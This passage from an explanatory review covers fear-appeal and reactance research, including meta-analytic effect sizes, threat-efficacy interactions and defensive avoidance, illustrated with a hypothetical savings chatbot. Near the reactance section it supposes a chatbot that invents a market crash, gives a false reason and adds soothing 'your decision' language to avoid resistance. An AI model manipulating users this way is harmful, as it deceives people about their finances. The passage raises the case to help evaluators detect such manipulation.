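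The interval allows other readings because it includes a loss or a gain about as large as the average effect of a fear appeal. Individual results varied widely (I² = 93%). In one of Leventhal's 1965 experiments, among 59 people who had already been vaccinated, the highest level of fear did far worse than the middle level (−2.58). In a 1966 study by Chu, among 225 people who received a low-efficacy message, the highest level did far better (1.06). An average near zero could mean that extra alarm rarely matters, or that it often matters and the gains cancel the losses. The second possibility would fit Janis and Leventhal's view that the best level of fear varies.

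Tannenbaum and colleagues could not tell why messages depicting the most fear were no more persuasive than those depicting a middle level. The strongest messages may not have frightened people any more than the middle ones did. If so, the limit is on how much fear a leaflet or film can arouse, and a chatbot that learns what a particular user dreads might exceed it. If people were more afraid but no more persuaded, the limit is on how much fear can persuade, and it should apply to chatbots too. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend studies that cover a wide range of depicted fear and measure how afraid people feel at each level.

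### Whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that "there are no identified circumstances under which [fear appeals] backfire". They mean that no category they examined had an average effect significantly below zero. The lowest average was −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.18), for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. Because these are averages across broad categories, individual messages could still backfire.

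The meta-analysis lists 248 samples, and the effect was below zero in 70 of them and exactly zero in nine. Chance produces some negative results in small samples even when the true effect is positive. But if each study split its participants evenly between two groups, about a dozen of the 70 negative results are statistically significant on their own. If no fear appeal had any effect, chance would produce about six significant negative results. Because the average effect is well above zero, chance should have produced even fewer.

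The most negative result comes from a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, in which a frightening message urged people to take a one-time action to detect disease. The message moved the 52 smokers, who had the most reason to worry, away from the advice, with an effect of −1.57. Among the 48 non-smokers, the effect was −0.02. On the same assumption about group sizes, the interval for the smokers runs from about −2.2 to −0.9, so chance is a poor explanation for their result.

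#### The range for a new study

Tannenbaum and colleagues do not give the range in which a new study's effect should fall, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures.

1. The interval around the average is 0.13 wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.033.
2. The square of the standard error is roughly the variance of the results divided by the number of samples. The variance is therefore about 248 × 0.033², or 0.27.
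3. I² attributes 85% of that variance to real differences between studies. This comes to 0.23, and its square root, the standard deviation of the true effects, is 0.48.
4. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 × 0.48, or 0.94, of the average of 0.29.

The resulting range, −0.65 to 1.23, is approximate because the calculation treats all the samples as equally precise. On the same assumptions, about 27% of true effects would be negative.

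In the savings example, if half of users would switch funds without a frightening message, a message at the bottom of the range would reduce that share to 24%, and one at the top would raise it to 90%. If only 5% would switch without one, the shares would be 1.6% and 33%. The confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35 is much narrower because it describes only the average effect. An evaluator testing one chatbot on one kind of decision needs the wider range.

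Bigsby and Albarracín report an I² of only 23%, which would imply a much narrower range, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Theirs seems to come from a model whose weights already account for real differences between studies, which leaves little variation for I² to measure. Some of the spread in the 2015 data arises because the studies used different comparison groups and outcomes. An evaluator who holds both constant could expect a somewhat narrower range, but the published figures don't show how much narrower.

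#### How an average hides opposite effects

Suppose four experiments have true effects of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The average effect is 0.3, even though the message in the last experiment had the opposite of its intended effect. Running more experiments of the same four kinds would make the estimated average more precise, but the last effect would still be negative.

Opposing effects can also partly cancel out within a single experiment. If a frightening reply leads 20 of 100 savers to switch who would otherwise have stayed, and 8 to stay who would otherwise have switched, the measured effect is a net gain of 12 switches. Researchers can't identify the 8, because they can't observe what each saver would have done without the reply. A small average effect can therefore result from a larger number of changed decisions, some in each direction.

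Driving research suggests that people do differ in this way. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with 3,044 people. In five of them, the response depended on self-esteem. People who took pride in their driving said they would take more risks after a reminder of death.

### From fear to intention to action

Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed the three outcomes separately and found average effects of 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. These figures show little sign of a gap between intention and behaviour, but the evidence on behaviour is weaker. Only 70 samples measured behaviour, compared with 163 for intentions, and its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.42, with an I² of 92%. The averages also come largely from different studies, so they do not show whether the people who formed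 an intention acted on it.

In Limbu and Huhmann's review, 38 studies measured the intention to get vaccinated, and 18 of those found a significant increase. Only one article, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people actually got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same in both groups. One null result is not enough to conclude that fear appeals have no effect on uptake. Many of the other studies are also imperfect tests of fear, because they compared messages about the harms of staying unvaccinated with messages about the benefits of vaccination, so the comparison group saw a persuasive message too.

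Limbu and Huhmann cite a meta-analysis by Kim and Hunter in which the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.46. If a fear appeal changes behaviour only by changing intentions, its effect on behaviour should be roughly the effect on intentions multiplied by that correlation:

0.31 × 0.46 = 0.14

A d of 0.14 is about half the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for behaviour, and close to the 0.11 that Peters and colleagues found. It is only a rough estimate, because the correlation compares the behaviour of people with different intentions, and an intention that a message has just created may be weaker than one a person has held for years. An effect of this size would raise the share of savers who switch from 5% to about 6%, or from 50% to about 56%.

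The gap between intentions and behaviour should be smaller when acting on a plan takes less time and effort. Limbu and Huhmann list long queues, vaccine shortages and changes of circumstance among the things that stop people from getting a planned vaccination. A chatbot can remove many such obstacles by putting a link to the fund in the same reply as the warning. The gap might therefore be smaller for a chatbot than for a poster, though none of these meta-analyses tested that.

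Carey and colleagues found a gap at an earlier step, between fear and intention. Frightening road safety messages raised fear a great deal (a correlation of 0.64, equivalent to a d of about 1.7) but did not change intentions (0.02). Their correlation with safer driving was 0.03, equivalent to a d of about 0.06 and not significantly different from zero. The correlation with speed in a driving simulator or a video-based test was slightly larger (0.08) but also not significant.

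This contrast is limited because only four of the 13 studies measured fear, and only two of those also measured intentions. The large effect on fear and the lack of effect on driving therefore come mostly from different experiments, which may have used films of different quality.

A better comparison comes from the 71 samples in which Tannenbaum and colleagues could check how much fear people felt. In those samples, the frightening messages raised fear by an average d of 1.00 and moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.30. The persuasive effect was about the same, 0.28, in the 177 samples without a measure of fear. These figures do not prove that fear caused the persuasion, since the messages could also have aroused disgust or anger, or informed people about a danger. But they do suggest that if an evaluator measures how frightened users are and treats that as an estimate of how much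 their decisions will change, the estimate will usually be far too high.

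## Experiments that vary threat and remedy together

Most fear appeal experiments vary how frightening a message is and keep the remedy the same. They can show how well warnings work on average, but not whether a warning needs a believable remedy to work, as Witte's model predicts. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To measure it, an experiment has to vary both threat and remedy and include every combination of the two.

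### Four versions of the savings reply

Suppose 400 savers ask the chatbot about their money, and it suggests that they all move some of it out of shares. It adds the warning about a crash for a random half of them. In each half, it tells 100 savers about a fund that kept its value through the last two crashes and takes five minutes to switch to. The table gives invented figures for how many of the 100 savers in each group move money.

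| | No fund described | Fund described |
|---|---|---|
| No crash warning | 20 | 26 |
| Crash warning | 18 | 40 |

The warning reduces the number of savers who move money by 2 when the fund isn't described and increases it by 14 when it is. The difference between these two effects, 16, is the interaction. Comparing the fund's effects gives the same figure, because describing the fund adds 6 savers without the warning and 22 with it. If 34 savers had moved money after the warning alone, the warning would have added 14 whether or not the fund was described, and there would be no interaction.

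An experiment that leaves out some of the cells cannot separate these possibilities. Moussaoui and colleagues tested a Red Cross course that showed the dangers to every participant, so their experiment could show whether advice adds anything to a warning, but not whether a warning adds anything to advice. In the savings example, an experimenter with only the bottom row would see the fund add 22 savers and might credit the combination of crash and fund, when the fund could have added just as many without the crash.

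An interaction can also appear in percentages but not in d, because the same d corresponds to a larger percentage-point change when the base rate is close to 50%. Here the warning's effect is d = −0.07 without the fund and d = 0.35 with it, so the interaction appears on both scales.

### Six studies that measured behaviour

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that had all four cells and measured behaviour. One of the three wrote on the blog Sciencer (2016) that they thought earlier reviewers had not selected studies rigorously enough. In their view, experimenters testing whether fear can work must also raise some participants' confidence in dealing with the threat.

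In the six studies that qualified, a more frightening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Averaging over both levels of efficacy hides this pattern, which may be why Peters and colleagues found an overall effect on behaviour of only 0.11.

The disputed condition combines high threat with low efficacy. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* (Brewer, Hall and Noar, 2018) lists two estimates for it from the 2013 meta-analysis. The more frightening message had an effect of −0.31 across six studies and −0.14 across seven, neither significantly different from zero.

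The estimates from the six studies imply a result for every cell. People who received neither the threat nor the remedy are the baseline, at 0. The threat alone puts people at −0.31. People who received both should be 0.71 higher than those who received only the threat, at 0.40. The threat adds 0.31 for people who have the remedy, so the remedy alone should put people at 0.09. The last column of the table converts these figures for savers, half of whom would move money after the plainest reply.

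| Message | d relative to neither | Savers who move money |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| Remedy only | 0.09 | 54% |
| Threat only | −0.31 | 36% |
| Both | 0.40 | 67% |

These figures are approximate, because averages from separate calculations may not add up exactly. If the estimate for the low-efficacy cell is right, a warning alone would stop about 14 savers in 100 from doing what it urged.

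The estimate could easily be wrong, though. The effect of −0.31 is not significant at the 5% level, so its 95% interval includes zero and must run at least from −0.62 to 0. The true effect could even be positive. If the set of seven studies is the original six plus one, and each study counts equally, the warning in the extra study had an effect of about 0.9 at both levels of efficacy. Adding that one experiment, in which the remedy made almost no difference, would then have cut the estimated harm by more than half.

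### Messages without an efficacy statement

Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at many more studies and asked a broader question, whether fear appeals have a different effect when they include an efficacy statement. They counted any assurance that the recommended action works or that the recipient can carry it out. The average effect was 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) in the 92 samples whose messages included such a statement and 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) in the 154 samples whose messages did not.

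On average, frightening people without reassuring them still moved them towards the recommendation, about half as far as doing both. This supports the weak hypothesis, that messages without reassurance work less well or not at all, and counts against the strong hypothesis, that they backfire.

But the two averages come mostly from different experiments, and the messages with an efficacy statement may also have been better written. A fairer test compares people within one experiment, and the meta-analysis lists several pairs of samples that allow this. The table shows pairs from experiments by Smalec and Klingle, Smerecnik and Ruiter, Sturges and Rogers, and Wong and Cappella. Each figure is the effect of the more frightening message compared with a less frightening one or none.

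| Experiment | Outcome | Low efficacy | High efficacy | People (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle, 2000 | Behaviour | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22, 22 |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter, 2010 | Intention | −0.19 | 0.76 | 30, 30 |
| Sturges and Rogers, 1996, children | Intention | 0.02 | 0.43 | 30, 37 |
| Sturges and Rogers, 1996, teenagers | Intention | 0.05 | 0.32 | 23, 22 |
| Sturges and Rogers, 1996, adults | Intention | −0.34 | 0.27 | 31, 38 |
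| Wong and Cappella, 2009 | Intention | −0.01 | 0.81 | 277, 278 |

The frightening message did better with high efficacy in every pair. With low efficacy, the effects were close to zero or negative, well below the average of 0.21. The largest pair, from Wong and Cappella, shows no effect at low efficacy and a large one at high efficacy.

Smalec and Klingle's experiment, which tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help, has the widest gap. The high-efficacy version said that seeking help would be easy and only required talking to someone. The low-efficacy version warned that it would "probably be pretty difficult to admit to some stranger". The intervals here assume that Smalec and Klingle split each sample evenly. The interval for the low-efficacy effect runs from about −1.5 to 0.3, so the low-efficacy message may not have backfired. The difference between the two effects is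 2.0, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.3. This small experiment therefore gives good evidence of an interaction but weak evidence of harm.

Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise among women suggests the opposite. Telling the women that they were personally at risk had an effect of 1.42 on intentions when the message said nothing about efficacy. The effect was 0.75 when the message also said that exercise prevents heart attacks, −0.11 when it instead included a self-efficacy statement that people have a built-in urge for physical activity, and 1.22 when it included both statements. Each figure comes from only 40 women. The women may also have already believed that exercise works, in which case the message did not need to persuade them.

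### Which kind of reassurance helps

Unlike Tannenbaum and colleagues, Bigsby and Albarracín distinguished statements praising the remedy from those praising the recipient's abilities across their 158 comparisons.

Fear appeals that included positive response efficacy information had an average effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour. Those without any response efficacy information averaged 0.18. Positive self-efficacy information made no such difference, with averages of 0.29 when present and 0.31 when absent. For the savings chatbot, this suggests that saying the fund kept its value in past crashes matters more than saying the switch takes five minutes.

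The evidence on self-efficacy is thinner than those averages suggest. Of the 44 comparisons with positive self-efficacy information, 37 also had positive response efficacy information, which leaves only seven with self-efficacy information alone. In the statistical model that separates the two, the estimated gain was 0.11 for self-efficacy information (interval −0.29 to 0.50) and 0.49 for response efficacy information. The data don't rule out that self-efficacy information helps about as much as response efficacy information.

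Bigsby and Albarracín found experiments that varied both fear and efficacy in only 15 of their 84 manuscripts. Only Wurtele and Maddux's varied self-efficacy and response efficacy independently. The 15 manuscripts provided 19 comparisons with 2,166 people. Among people who saw the frightening message, those who also received positive efficacy information scored an average of 0.79 higher on intentions and behaviour. The gain was 0.73 from response efficacy information alone and 0.81 from both kinds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

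The 0.79 is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour, although the two sets of studies may overlap. It is much larger than the 0.17 gap between the averages for messages with and without response efficacy information. One reason may be that experimenters who vary efficacy make the two versions very different on purpose. Many of the low-efficacy versions describe the remedy as poor, so part of the 0.79 may come from discouraging one group rather than reassuring the other.

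The 0.79 does not establish an interaction either, because Bigsby and Albarracín calculated it using only the high-fear groups, which correspond to the bottom row of the savings table. Efficacy information might raise intentions just as much in people who haven't been frightened. They describe a 2008 experiment by Nabi and colleagues in which men who thought they knew a lot about the topic were more persuaded by a message containing only efficacy information than by a strong or weak fear appeal. Women who thought they knew a lot reacted similarly to all the messages.

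Other reviewers have given self-efficacy more weight. Witte and Allen, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change. Bigsby and Albarracín converted Witte and Allen's results to d and got effects on behaviour of 0.26 for response efficacy statements and 0.25 for self-efficacy statements. Ruiter, Kessels, Peters and Kok summarised six meta-analyses in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* and concluded that information about coping, especially about self-efficacy, matters more for protective action than threatening information does.

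A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. They studied interventions, including fear appeals, meant to make people take a risk more seriously. They grouped the interventions by whether participants' beliefs about efficacy had actually risen, rather than by what the messages contained. As Bigsby and Albarracín report the results, interventions that raised only perceived response efficacy did better than those that did not raise it, by 0.38 across eight studies. Interventions that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy did better than those that raised neither, by 0.98 across seven studies.

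So self-efficacy may matter a good deal when people feel it, but the usual messages about it often fail to produce that feeling. For example, a leaflet that calls quitting easy is unlikely to change the mind of a smoker who has failed to quit four times. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy messages in their studies may have been weaker than the response efficacy messages.

But Sheeran's comparison also has a weakness, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive a message but not to believe it. An intervention that raised both beliefs was probably longer, clearer or better suited to its audience than one that raised neither, and any of these advantages could have changed behaviour directly. The 0.98 therefore probably overstates what self-efficacy adds.

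Some fear appeals cast doubt on the remedy. Smerecnik and Ruiter's low-efficacy version, for instance, told readers, "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV". Fear appeals with negative response efficacy information still had an average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons, although most theories imply that frightening people and then undermining the remedy should backfire. Those with negative self-efficacy information averaged 0.09 across ten comparisons, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23.

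Bigsby and Albarracín offer two explanations, both of them guesses. Experimenters may have made the frightening messages more persuasive in other ways, or any mention of efficacy, even a discouraging one, may prompt people to consider what they could do. Few studies of this kind exist, probably because many researchers think it is unethical to frighten people and then tell them nothing will help.

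### The 2018 dispute

In 2018 Kok, Peters and three colleagues argued in *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence: The false belief in fear appeals* that a threatening message has no effect, or may backfire, unless the audience has both high response efficacy and high self-efficacy. Much of the debate concerned the frightening pictures on cigarette packs. According to Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they reasoned that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting, so there are no good grounds to expect the pictures to work.

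The argument led to a rule that Peters and colleagues had already stated in 2013, that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the intervention raises efficacy. Under this rule, fear appeals are rarely justified for the people who most need to change, because many of them doubt that they can.

Brewer and colleagues answered with a randomised trial in which 2,149 smokers carried packs with either picture warnings or the existing US text warnings for four weeks. The picture warnings increased attempts to quit, although they came with no self-efficacy message. If that result holds, the first step of the argument fails, at least for warnings that people see many times a day. Brewer and colleagues also disputed Kok and colleagues' use of an earlier trial, which, with only 56 participants, was too small to detect an effect on smoking.

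White and Albarracín replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The average effect on behaviour that Tannenbaum and colleagues found supports that claim, but the average includes messages with efficacy statements, and Kok and colleagues had never denied that those can work. Brewer and colleagues set out more relevant figures for behaviour alone. The effect was 0.43 with an efficacy statement and 0.14 without one, which was not significantly different from zero.

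Both sides concluded too much from nonsignificant results. Brewer and colleagues wrote that the two meta-analyses demonstrate that fear appeals without efficacy statements "do not backfire", but an estimate of −0.31 with an interval extending to at least −0.62 does not demonstrate this. Peters and colleagues concluded that threat has an effect only under high efficacy, but their data on low efficacy are also compatible with harm and possibly with a small benefit.

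The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Brewer and colleagues accepted that pack warnings would probably work better with a self-efficacy message and that campaigners should include one whenever possible. Kok and colleagues accepted that other determinants of behaviour matter and that the strong hypothesis remained in dispute. Both expected a threat to have at most a small effect on people with low efficacy unless something raised that efficacy.

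The remaining disagreement was partly about what to do under uncertainty. A 2012 lawsuit had held up the US picture warnings, in part because the government wanted to print a quitting helpline number on them. Brewer and colleagues therefore thought the realistic choice might be between a frightening picture without the number and no picture. Given that choice, they considered even a small effect across millions of smokers worth having. Kok and colleagues wanted campaigners to first find out what best predicts quitting, and doubted it would be fear.

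### Why the estimates differ

The table shows the effects of frightening messages with and without efficacy information. The figures for Bigsby and Albarracín cover only response efficacy information.

| Source | Outcome | With efficacy | Without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, six studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |
| Peters and colleagues, seven studies | Behaviour | 0.40 | −0.14 (not significant) |
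| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Behaviour | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Intentions | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

All the estimates fall between 0.31 and 0.43 when the warning includes efficacy information, but they range from −0.31 to 0.27 when it doesn't. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the effect of warnings without efficacy information.

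The choice of outcome accounts for some of that range. Without an efficacy statement, the effect on intentions was almost twice the effect on behaviour. A bare warning may frighten a saver into deciding to act, but the saver may then do nothing because they don't know what would help. Pooling intentions with behaviour therefore makes bare warnings look more effective than counting behaviour alone.

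Inclusion rules account for more of the difference. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that deliberately varied efficacy, which excluded most of the literature. Tannenbaum and colleagues also accepted messages that didn't mention efficacy. People who read such a message may still trust a remedy they already know, such as the tetanus vaccine, whereas telling them the remedy is unreliable is an attempt to remove that trust. The average of 0.21 without an efficacy statement and the −0.31 under low efficacy could both be roughly right, because they describe people with different beliefs about the remedy.

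Some evidence counts against this explanation. If deliberate discouragement were the cause, messages that deny response efficacy should do worse than messages that omit it, but Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.23 for messages that deny it and 0.18 for messages that omit it. These averages come from different studies, though, and the pairs from single experiments mostly show effects near or below zero at low efficacy.

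Meta-analyses also differ on whether threat and efficacy interact at all. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit tested for an interaction between threat and response efficacy information in their 2007 meta-analysis. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the interactions of response efficacy with severity and susceptibility were between 0.09 and 0.14 for intentions and behaviour, and that none was significant. The six studies that measured behaviour imply an interaction of 0.31 − (−0.31), or 0.62. The averages from Tannenbaum and colleagues imply 0.43 − 0.21, or 0.22, if differences between the studies do not distort the comparison.

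An interaction of 0.22 would be very hard to detect in an experiment of the usual size. With n people in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is about 2/√n when the outcome is a rating scale. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true interaction must be about 2.8 times the standard error. That requires about 82 people per cell for an interaction of 0.62, and about 650 per cell, or 2,600 in total, for one of 0.22. The 19 comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín used averaged 114 people in their high-fear groups, or about 57 per cell.

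On present evidence, an evaluator can expect a frightening message to have more effect when the recipient believes in the remedy, with an average d of about 0.3 to 0.4. A bare warning probably has a smaller effect on behaviour, and nobody has shown whether it harms people who see no way to avoid the threat. To detect harm as large as −0.31 on a rating scale, an experiment would need about 160 people who receive the bare warning and 160 who receive a calm reply without a remedy. A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to transfer the money, requires about a fifth more people than the rating scale does if half would transfer it anyway, and about six times as many if only 5% would.

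## When people resist frightening messages

Suppose the savings chatbot warns two savers, Anna and Ben, about a crash and advises them to switch funds. Neither moves any money. Anna replies that nobody tells her what to do with her savings, and lists reasons the forecast is wrong. Ben changes the subject, closes the app and doesn't open it again for a month.

Anna shows reactance because she feels pushed, while Ben shows defensive avoidance because he feels afraid. Witte's model treats both as ways of controlling fear, but people also show reactance to messages that aren't frightening, such as an order to floss. A politer recommendation might therefore have persuaded only Anna, and a calmer account of the crash might have persuaded only Ben.

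### Reactance and how researchers measure it

Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, describe its four steps. People believe they are free to choose, something threatens that freedom, the threat produces reactance, and reactance moves them to restore the freedom. People can restore it most directly by doing the forbidden thing, so Anna might buy more shares. She could also restore it indirectly, by rejecting the advice or deciding that the chatbot is incompetent.

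"Threat" means something different here than in fear appeal research. Reactance researchers use it for language that threatens the reader's freedom to choose, such as "you must switch today." "A crash could halve your savings" describes a danger but leaves the decision with the reader.

Brehm thought researchers could only infer reactance. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tried to measure it, using forceful and mild messages about flossing and binge drinking. They compared several accounts of what reactance consists of, including anger alone, negative thoughts alone, and a mixture in which the two act as one. The mixture fitted the data best. Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people.

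Researchers now usually measure reactance by asking participants how much they agree with a set of statements. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical set. Four statements measured perceived threat to freedom, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". Four more measured anger, and three measured negative thoughts. Only anger and negative thoughts count as reactance because, in the theory, perceived threat causes reactance.

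One of the statements about freedom is "The message tried to manipulate me". Users' answers record only what they noticed, so an AI evaluator can't rely on them to measure manipulation. A user who believed in a crash the chatbot had invented would disagree with the statement, and a user might agree with it because the chatbot was bossy, even if it told the truth.

### What provokes it

In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025) compared a request with a command. In April 2021 they recruited 190 Americans who had not completed their COVID-19 vaccinations. They randomly assigned each person to see one of two versions of an invented Twitter post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. One version included "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible" and the other "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you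 are eligible!"

On a seven-point scale, perceived threat to freedom averaged 3.09 after the request and 3.97 after the command (d = 0.62). Participants who felt more threatened reported more reactance, and those who reported more reactance had a less favourable attitude to vaccination. By multiplying the effects at each step, Richards and colleagues estimated that the command lowered attitudes by 0.24 points on another seven-point scale (interval 0.08 to 0.48). This effect, a d of about 0.17, is far smaller than the effect on perceived threat. Every participant saw some version of the post, so the experiment can't show whether the command was worse than no post. It also didn't record whether anyone got vaccinated.

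The newest meta-analysis, Shi and Li's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and found similarly modest correlations. Language that threatened freedom correlated at 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Anger in turn correlated at −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts correlated with it at −0.18.

Multiplying along the chain, as Boster and Mongeau did for fear, gives a rough estimate of what a commanding tone costs:

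through anger: 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05, equivalent to a d of about −0.10

through negative thoughts: 0.17 × −0.18 = −0.03, equivalent to a d of about −0.06

Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding the two would count some of the loss twice. The total loss is probably between 0.10 and 0.16, or between a third and a little over half of the average effect of a fear appeal. If half of savers would switch funds anyway, an average warning would raise that to about 63%. The same warning phrased as an order would raise it to between 56% and 59%.

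Even this may overstate how much anger weakens a message's effect, because experimenters can't assign anger at random. Anna may have been angry because she already disliked the idea of switching, and if so, she would have kept her shares whatever the chatbot's tone.

Describing losses does not seem to provoke reactance the way commands do. Shi and Li found almost no difference in reactance between messages about what people gain by following advice and messages about what they lose by ignoring it (an average correlation of −0.02). That average comes from only 12 results, and a message about losses isn't necessarily frightening. Still, the finding suggests that a chatbot could describe a crash in detail without annoying the user, as long as it didn't tell them what they had to do.

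Narrowing someone's options can provoke reactance even without forceful words. Bünzli and colleagues showed 240 Swiss residents advertisements that urged them to use public transport instead of cars. Each pair of advertisements had the same text but different images. On a five-point scale, participants rated the threat to their freedom 0.77 points higher when the image set a crossed-out picture of smoky cars beside a ticked picture of a train than when it showed no such contrast. The researchers attribute this to the contrast reducing many possible choices to two. An angry face instead of a happy one added 0.55 points, and a photograph taken from below, so that the person seemed to loom over the viewer, added 0.25.

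Participants in the first experiment saw both versions of every image and might have guessed the purpose of the study. Bünzli and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 259 people, who saw only one version of each kind, and again all three features increased perceived threat. Both experiments measured how persuasive people thought the advertisement was, not whether they took the train.

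The savings chatbot narrows the options in a similar way if it writes "either you switch today or you watch your savings disappear". Reactance theory also predicts more resistance when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. This is one reason to expect more resistance to a chatbot that is obviously selling a fund than to one that seems to be answering a question.

Some people resist more readily than others. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review, cites several studies that found more reactance in younger people than in older ones. Psychologists measure a lasting tendency towards reactance with statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". In the first Swiss experiment, people on the political right felt more threatened than people on the left by all the advertisements, including the mild ones, but the more threatening images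 did not affect them more.

Evaluators may not be able to predict reactance by counting commands in a transcript. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 people. It classified the features that made language threatening, such as "must", exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. The number of these features did not predict how strongly people reacted, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Ma and colleagues also found that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak.

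The experiments may also exaggerate how much reactance an ordinary chatbot would provoke, because some of their messages are ruder than any product would be. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* makes this criticism of an earlier organ donation study, whose forceful message began "Stop the denial!"

### What reduces it

People resist less when they are given a reason, even by a machine. *Don't touch that dial* examined how about 500 people reacted to a smart thermostat that changed its settings. Those given a reason had fewer negative thoughts (2.44 against 2.83, d ≈ 0.4) and less anger (1.49 against 1.77, d ≈ 0.3). The thermostat's wording also affected reactions, so people show reactance to machines as well as to human persuaders.

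Richards and colleagues list several other remedies from earlier research, and how well most of them work depends on how forceful the message is. Reminding readers at the end that the choice is theirs reduces reactance mainly after a forceful message. Warning people that a message may irritate them works mainly when the message turns out to be mild.

Richards and colleagues tested a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. The joke did not soften the command. Participants who found the post funnier reported less reactance, but apart from its effect through humor, the joke also increased reactance, and that increase was nearly twice as strong. The researchers suspect that the joke made the agency look flippant.

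A manipulative chatbot could use the same remedies. It could invent a crash, give a false reason and finish with "of course, it's entirely your decision". Anna might feel no reactance because nobody had pushed her, even though the chatbot had deceived her. Low reactance is therefore poor evidence that a conversation was honest. A model that developers train to avoid annoying its users could also become more persuasive without becoming more truthful.

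### Turning away from the threat

Closing an app is only one form of defensive avoidance. In a 2013 review, van 't Riet and Ruiter distinguished four defensive reactions to health information: avoiding it, denying it, reinterpreting it to make it less upsetting, and suppressing the thoughts and feelings it arouses. Only the first is easy to observe. Ben, for example, might read the chatbot's whole warning and then decide that crashes only hurt people who panic.

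In *Managing Fear Responses*, Ozarka, Teddy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people in New Zealand who smoked roll-your-own tobacco, all but one of them daily, about the picture warnings on the pouches. Several avoided the pictures by turning the pouch over or moving the tobacco into a tin. Others disputed the warnings or their relevance. One reasoned that non-smokers also get lung cancer, and a woman without children preferred the warnings about harm to children because they did not apply to her. A smaller number showed reactance, for example by asking why food carried no such pictures. Avoidance had become easier over the years as the pictures grew familiar.

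People may not notice that they are turning away, so interviews and questionnaires can miss it. In experiments published in 2014, Kessels, Ruiter and colleagues measured attention through brain responses. Smokers and non-smokers watched anti-smoking commercials, some more threatening than others, while listening for occasional odd sounds. About 300 milliseconds after such a sound, the brain produces an electrical response called the P300, which is larger when a person has more attention to spare. The response should therefore be smaller when a commercial absorbs the viewer.

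Non-smokers had smaller responses during the more threatening commercials, so the commercials were holding their attention. Smokers had larger responses, which means the people the threat concerned most were paying less attention to it, at least for those few seconds. The experiments could not show whether the smokers learned less from the commercials or were less likely to quit.

Other evidence also suggests that people avoid messages most when the threat is relevant to them, though the findings are not uniform. Ozarka and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which daily smokers were more likely than occasional smokers to look away from picture warnings. But after plain packaging replaced the brand designs, daily smokers looked at the warnings more than at the branding. Low efficacy seems to add to the effect of relevance. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen found the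 most defensive responses when strong fear appeals came with low-efficacy messages. The savers most likely to turn away from news of a crash would then be those who have a lot of money in shares and don't know what to do about it.

One explanation for the effect of relevance is that a warning can threaten people's view of themselves as sensible. Telling a smoker that cigarettes kill, for example, implies that the smoker has been foolish. Self-affirmation experiments test this explanation by bolstering participants' self-image before they read the threatening message, usually by having them write about a value that matters to them, such as family. In an experiment published by Sherman, Nelson and Steele in 2000, women read an article linking caffeine to breast disease. Coffee drinkers who had first affirmed a value accepted the conclusion more readily than those who had not.

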